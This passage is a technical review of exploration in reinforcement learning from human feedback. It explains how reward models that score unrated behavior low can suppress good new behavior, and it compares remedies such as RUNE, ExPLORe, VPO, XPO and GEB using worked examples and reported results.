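where w_E is the initial probability of the model that predicts zero reward after the event. If w_E is one in a million, a 99% pessimistic agent gets no protection from this bound. Limiting the risk to 1% would require β = 0.99999999, and far fewer useful patterns are that certain. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control would help, because it raises the probability of the true model and of those that agree with it so far. They don't offer a practical algorithm for a powerful agent, since the calculations are feasible only when the collection of world-models is very simple.

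## How good new behavior gets suppressed, and what restores it

An agent that avoids whatever its reward model scores low will also avoid good behavior that the model underrates. People then never see that behavior, so they can't correct the score. Most methods for fixing this score unrated behavior higher than the evidence supports until someone has rated it.

### The self-confirming loop

Suppose a delivery robot has learned a route that raters score at 0.6. A second route is worth 0.9, but nobody has rated it, so the reward model scores it 0.

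1. The robot learns to take the known route, because 0.6 is more than 0.
2. Raters watch clips of what the robot does, so they see only that route.
3. The reward model trains on their ratings. Its score for the known route gets more accurate, and its score for the other stays at 0.
4. The robot trains on the updated rewards and has no more reason to switch than before.

The robot loses 0.3 on every trip, but the loss doesn't show up in the data, because the reward model may predict every rating perfectly. If the model had overestimated the route instead, the robot would have taken it, raters would have seen the result, and their ratings would have corrected the error.

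Chance can break the loop if the new route is close to the old one. Suppose the robot has four actions and picks one at random 10% of the time. It takes any particular unfavored action with probability 0.025, so a route that differs in one action turns up about once in 40 trips. A route that needs ten particular unfavored actions has a probability of 0.025¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶, so even a billion trips would give only a one-in-ten-million chance of finding it. If raters recognized each correct action as progress, the robot could learn the actions one at a time, in about 400 tries.

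A penalty for moving away from the starting policy also preserves some variety. If the starting policy takes both routes equally often and the penalty weight is β = 0.1, the optimal policy takes the unrated route about once in 400 trips. At β = 0.05, it does so about once in 160,000 trips.

The loop doesn't even require a low default, as Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove. They study online direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons of its own answers without a separate reward model. In their example there are only two possible answers, and the starting model rarely gives the better one. With a fixed probability, every policy that training produces stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable score for

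$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds of feedback. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. Nobody has scored the better answer low. The model just doesn't write it often enough for anyone to compare it.

### When generalization helps and when it hurts

A reward model usually scores a new route by generalizing from the routes people have rated, so the score depends on which features it has learned to reward. Suppose every rated success ended at the correct doorstep and also passed to the left of a fountain. One reward model could put its weight on the doorstep and another on the fountain, and both would fit the ratings perfectly. If a new route reaches the correct doorstep but passes the fountain on the right, the first model scores it at about 0.6 and the second scores it at 0. Under the first model, a little random variation is enough for the robot to try the route.

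A similar problem arises when a robot backs away from an object to get a better grip, as Liang and colleagues discuss in their survey of robotic reward models. A model that measures distance to the goal can score the retreat as lost progress. A model that learned progress from elapsed time can reward the retreat whether or not it helps. A model that first writes out the remaining steps can reward the retreat if those steps include a new grasp.

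The model also scores new behavior too low if it resembles random behavior that the model has learned to score at 0. To balance a pole that starts out hanging, a cart has to swing it back and forth, which at first looks much like random movement. SDP's failure with expert data labeled 0 was an extreme case of this error.

In language models, the irrelevant feature is often stylistic. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests reward models and AI judges on pairs of answers that differ in one such feature. The models and judges preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and across all the features tested, their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. *CHARM* (2025) finds that reward models overvalue answers from certain language models. A reward model can therefore underrate a good answer that is written in plain paragraphs or comes from an unfamiliar source,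 even if the raters would have liked it.

Positive-unlabeled learning corrects only for hidden successes that look like the demonstrations, and changing the class prior η doesn't fix this. Suppose 30% of an agent's attempts succeed in the same way as the demonstrations, 20% succeed by a new method, and 50% fail. With η = 0.3, the ideal classifier scores the demonstrated method at 1 and both the new method and the failures at 0. Raising η to 0.5, the true share of successes, allows the classifier to accept more behavior, but the loss doesn't favor the new method over the failures, which are more common. The classifier can distinguish the new method from failures only through features the new method shares with the demonstrations, such as the same final image.

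### Asking raters about uncertain behavior

Christiano's team already chose questions by looking for disagreement among reward models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a 9-billion-parameter language model. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts, for every pair of answers, how likely a rater is to prefer the first. The program asks a rater to compare the pair for which the predictions vary most across the ensemble.

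One of their prompts asks whether a remark about the water in vegetables is positive or negative. The most informative pair of answers is "Positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched ordinary training on 200,000. A larger reward model trained on real human feedback made these comparisons in place of people. The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this projection extends fitted curves well beyond the data.

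Better questions account for only part of the gain. The ordinary method collected all its comparisons from the starting model, while the new one updated the model after every batch of 64. The new method also added a small positive constant to every training signal, which prevented the late collapse in performance that the team saw with earlier online methods. The constant makes whatever the model has just written slightly more likely, so it stabilizes training but doesn't introduce new behavior.

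Careful selection can't help with an answer the model never writes. In these experiments, the model chose each token from its five most likely options, so raters could never see an answer that required a less likely token. People may well approve of several good strategies, as the Pac-Man teachers did, but they have to see them first. The agent therefore also needs an incentive to try new behavior.

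### A bonus for disagreement

RUNE, one of the algorithms that SDP extends, supplies such a reason by rewarding the agent for reaching steps on which its reward models disagree. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train three reward models on the same comparisons, with different starting weights and different random batches. Each step then earns

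$$r = \text{mean}(s,a) + \beta_t\,\sigma(s,a), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the three predictions. This is the lower confidence bound with its penalty turned into a bonus. The weight β_t starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training. Depending on the decay rate ρ, it halves every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps.

A program with access to the true reward answered the questions. The table shows success rates at the end of training for some of the robot-arm tasks, averaged over five runs.

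| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Close a door | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Close a window | 500 | 86% | 99% |

RUNE did at least as well as the base method in every comparison, but the evidence for some of the gains is weaker than it appears. In two of the rows that rise from 80% to 100%, the base method's standard deviation is 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce, so the gain may come from a single run in five.

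The bonus is also small. The reward models' outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation of three predictions is at most 0.94 and the bonus is at most about 0.05. That is enough to decide between routes with nearly equal scores, but far too little to make the robot leave a route scored at 0.6 for one scored at 0. Its weight also shrinks on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone has rated the uncertain behavior.

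A low default can remove the bonus. If all three models learn from pseudo-labels that a kind of behavior is worth 0, they agree about it and σ is close to 0, so their disagreement no longer shows which behavior people haven't judged. Two of the three comparisons in which SDP lowered average performance used RUNE, which would fit this explanation, but neither drop was statistically significant.

### Optimistic labels for old recordings

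ExPLORe, the method from *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data*, applies the bonus to old recordings instead of the agent's new experience. The recordings show places the agent has not yet reached and how to get there, so the bonus can draw the agent to them, whereas a bonus on new experience draws it back to the edge of what it has already explored.

Li and colleagues label each recorded step with

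$$\hat r(s,a) + \frac{1}{L}\,\big\lVert f(s,a) - \bar f(s,a)\big\rVert^2$$

Here f̄ is a network with fixed random weights and L = 256 outputs. A second network, f, learns to reproduce those outputs on every step the agent takes, so the mismatch between the two networks' outputs shrinks on steps like those the agent has taken. RUNE's bonus instead shrinks on a fixed schedule.

In the delivery example, suppose an old recording shows the unrated route and the bonus raises its label from 0 to 0.8, so the robot tries it. The label then settles at the route's true value. If that value is 0.9, the robot keeps the route. If it is 0.3, the robot goes back to the known route after a few poor trips.

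The team tested ExPLORe on twelve simulated tasks that give reward only for success, including six mazes. One baseline used the same learning algorithm but gave every recorded step the minimum reward, as UDS does. Only ExPLORe largely matched an agent given the true rewards for the recordings. In the mazes, every step earns −1 until the robot reaches the goal, so the minimum label is correct almost everywhere. The optimistic label worked better, despite being wrong almost everywhere, because it gave the agent a reason to visit each part of the maze. Agents also covered much more of the maze with optimistic labels than with the reward model's plain predictions.

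Optimism mattered less when the recordings already showed behavior that led toward success. On three tasks with a simulated hand, whose recordings include human demonstrations, predictions without added optimism were competitive. On three robot-arm tasks with 100 times as many recordings, a method that starts its attempts by imitating the recordings performed about as well as the agent with true rewards, and ExPLORe had no real advantage over it.

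Researchers tested ExPLORe in a large maze after deleting parts of the recordings. It still did almost as well as the agent with true rewards when they kept only 1% of the recorded steps. It also worked when they deleted every step that moved toward the goal, although the agent with true rewards failed. But when they deleted all the steps near the goal, ExPLORe never succeeded, because no optimistic labels remained to lead the agent there. Adding a second bonus for new experience solved this problem.

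In ExPLORe, the agent gets the true reward from the environment once it reaches a new place. With a learned reward, a person would have to judge the new behavior to settle its label, and the agent might keep returning to a bad place until then.

### Optimism for language models

For language models, the recent methods mostly avoid measuring uncertainty directly. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), or VPO, builds optimism into the fitting of the reward model:

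$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \Big\{ L(r) - \alpha \max_\pi J(r,\pi) \Big\}$$

L(r) is the usual loss on the comparisons, and J is a policy's predicted reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, the formula favors the one that gives its best policy the highest J. VPO uses this version when the model can collect new feedback. With a fixed dataset, VPO changes the minus sign to a plus, which makes the formula pessimistic.

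XPO, the method from *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i) \;-\; \sum \log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

The second sum is the ordinary loss, with y⁺ preferred to y⁻. The new term makes answers ỹ sampled from the starting model π₀ less likely. Probabilities must sum to 1, so other answers become more likely, unless the comparisons make them less likely. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β that can affect ordinary online DPO.

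The test of XPO used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three rounds of training, and an AI judge in place of people. XPO scored 29.4 on one chat benchmark and 27.2 on another, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the bonus. A different random seed can move these scores by three or four points, so the gains could be noise.

The number of comparisons XPO's guarantee requires still grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, by a factor of about 55 for each point added to the range. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) replaces the bonus on rewards with a bonus on preferences to remove this exponential growth.

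*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) raises a more basic objection. It proves that, under the standard KL penalty, reward models trained with and without the bonus in VPO's formula, taken literally, lead to the same policies. The bonus depends on what a policy can achieve while staying near the starting model, so it favors answers that model already gives. In practice, VPO and similar methods use approximations that happen to avoid the problem. The paper's method, GEB, directly lowers the probability of the starting model's rejected answers.

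The table gives win rates over the starting model for two language models. SELM is another optimistic method from 2024.

| Method | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB (three versions) | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The three earlier methods beat plain DPO in only three of six cases, and even GEB's advantage is small. GEB helped more on hard math, where the team trained only on problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. On an olympiad benchmark, the model trained with plain DPO found a correct answer within 16 attempts on 57.8% of the problems, compared with 64.6% to 65.8% for models trained with GEB. Optimism should matter most on hard problems, because ordinary sampling seldom produces a correct answer to reinforce.

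Two papers from 2026 return to explicit uncertainty bonuses. The algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, fits a reward model, and adds a bonus for uncertainty before updating the policy. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also designs an uncertainty bonus.

### Do learned rewards reduce variety?

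If low defaults suppress new methods, trained models should use fewer of them. Language models often do lose variety in training, but researchers disagree about which stage is responsible. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) cites controlled experiments from 2024 in which variety survived supervised fine-tuning but dropped after RLHF. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that several versions of one model family lost variety at different stages. In one version, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the original variety on grade-school math, the largest loss from any single stage other than supervised fine-tuning.

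A checker supplied the reward in that math training, so a correct solution should have received the same reward whichever method it used. Some wrongly rejected answers may have contributed to the collapse, but it can happen without them. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the same collapse when every correct solution gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one gets 0. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximizing expected reward itself.

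Training can suppress a good method even if nobody gives it a low reward. Suppose a policy solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Both methods earn a reward of 1, and failure earns 0. In the simplest form of policy training, the average push toward a method is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, here 0.4. Method A gets a push of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and method B gets 0.06. If the policy has one adjustable score per outcome and training follows these pushes, it will use A 95% of the time and B only 4% by the time it succeeds in 99% of attempts. B's share of the successes falls from a quarter to a twenty-fifth.

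Disagreement among raters has a similar effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF and DPO greatly overrepresent the majority's preference. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers and the starting model gives both equally often, the optimal policy with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1 gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time. People have rated both answers, so a missing label can't be the cause.

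Suppressed behavior can also be hard to measure. GEB's large gain on hard problems suggests that it found solutions plain DPO missed, but in a separate chat experiment it barely changed a standard measure of variety in wording. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 84.2% with plain DPO and 84.2% to 84.5% with GEB. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) argues that variety in wording and variety in approach can differ in math. A model could therefore lose a whole method of solution while its phrasing stays as varied as before.

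None of these studies isolates the effect of the low default. A test would train several reward models that differ only in the value they give to unrated behavior, optimize the same policy against each for equally long, and count how many distinct good methods survive. ExPLORe's comparison with the minimum label comes closest, because the learning algorithm stays the same. But its agents receive true rewards when they arrive, and each maze has a single goal. The loop follows logically, but its contribution to the loss of variety in today's language models is unknown.

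### What a bad attempt costs

Optimism leads an agent to try behavior that often turns out to be bad. Suppose 5% of unrated routes are worth 0.9 and the rest are worth 0, and the robot needs ten trips to judge one. On each trip along a worthless route, the robot loses the 0.6 it could have received on another route, so the average loss per test is 0.95 × 10 × 0.6 = 5.7. The average gain on each later trip is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, so it takes 380 later trips to make up the loss.

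In simulation, there are few other drawbacks. A simulated fall ends with a reset, and one of ExPLORe's 300,000-step maze runs took about two hours on a single GPU. A physical robot acting 25 times a second would need a little over three hours for the same number of steps. The bigger difference comes from the number of runs. The maze experiments required 360, which a lab can spread over many GPUs. A single robot would have to run for 50 days without a break, and someone would have to pick it up after each fall.

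Damage changes the calculation more than time does. If one in ten trips on a bad route causes damage equivalent to 100 units of reward, the average loss per test rises from 5.7 units to about 101, and the robot needs about 6,700 later trips to make up for it. If the damage is irreversible, later trips may never make up for it.

Trying new behavior in text is closer to trying it in simulation as long as only raters see the answers, because a bad draft wastes just a few seconds of a rater's attention. Mistakes do more harm when users see the experimental answers or when the model tries out new actions, such as running commands on a computer.

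ExPLORe's reliance on old recordings is an advantage where mistakes have serious consequences. Its bonus draws the agent toward places that a machine has already reached, which should be less dangerous than rewarding anything unfamiliar. The drawback, seen in the result from the damaged maze data, is that the agent may not find the best behavior if the recordings never come near it.
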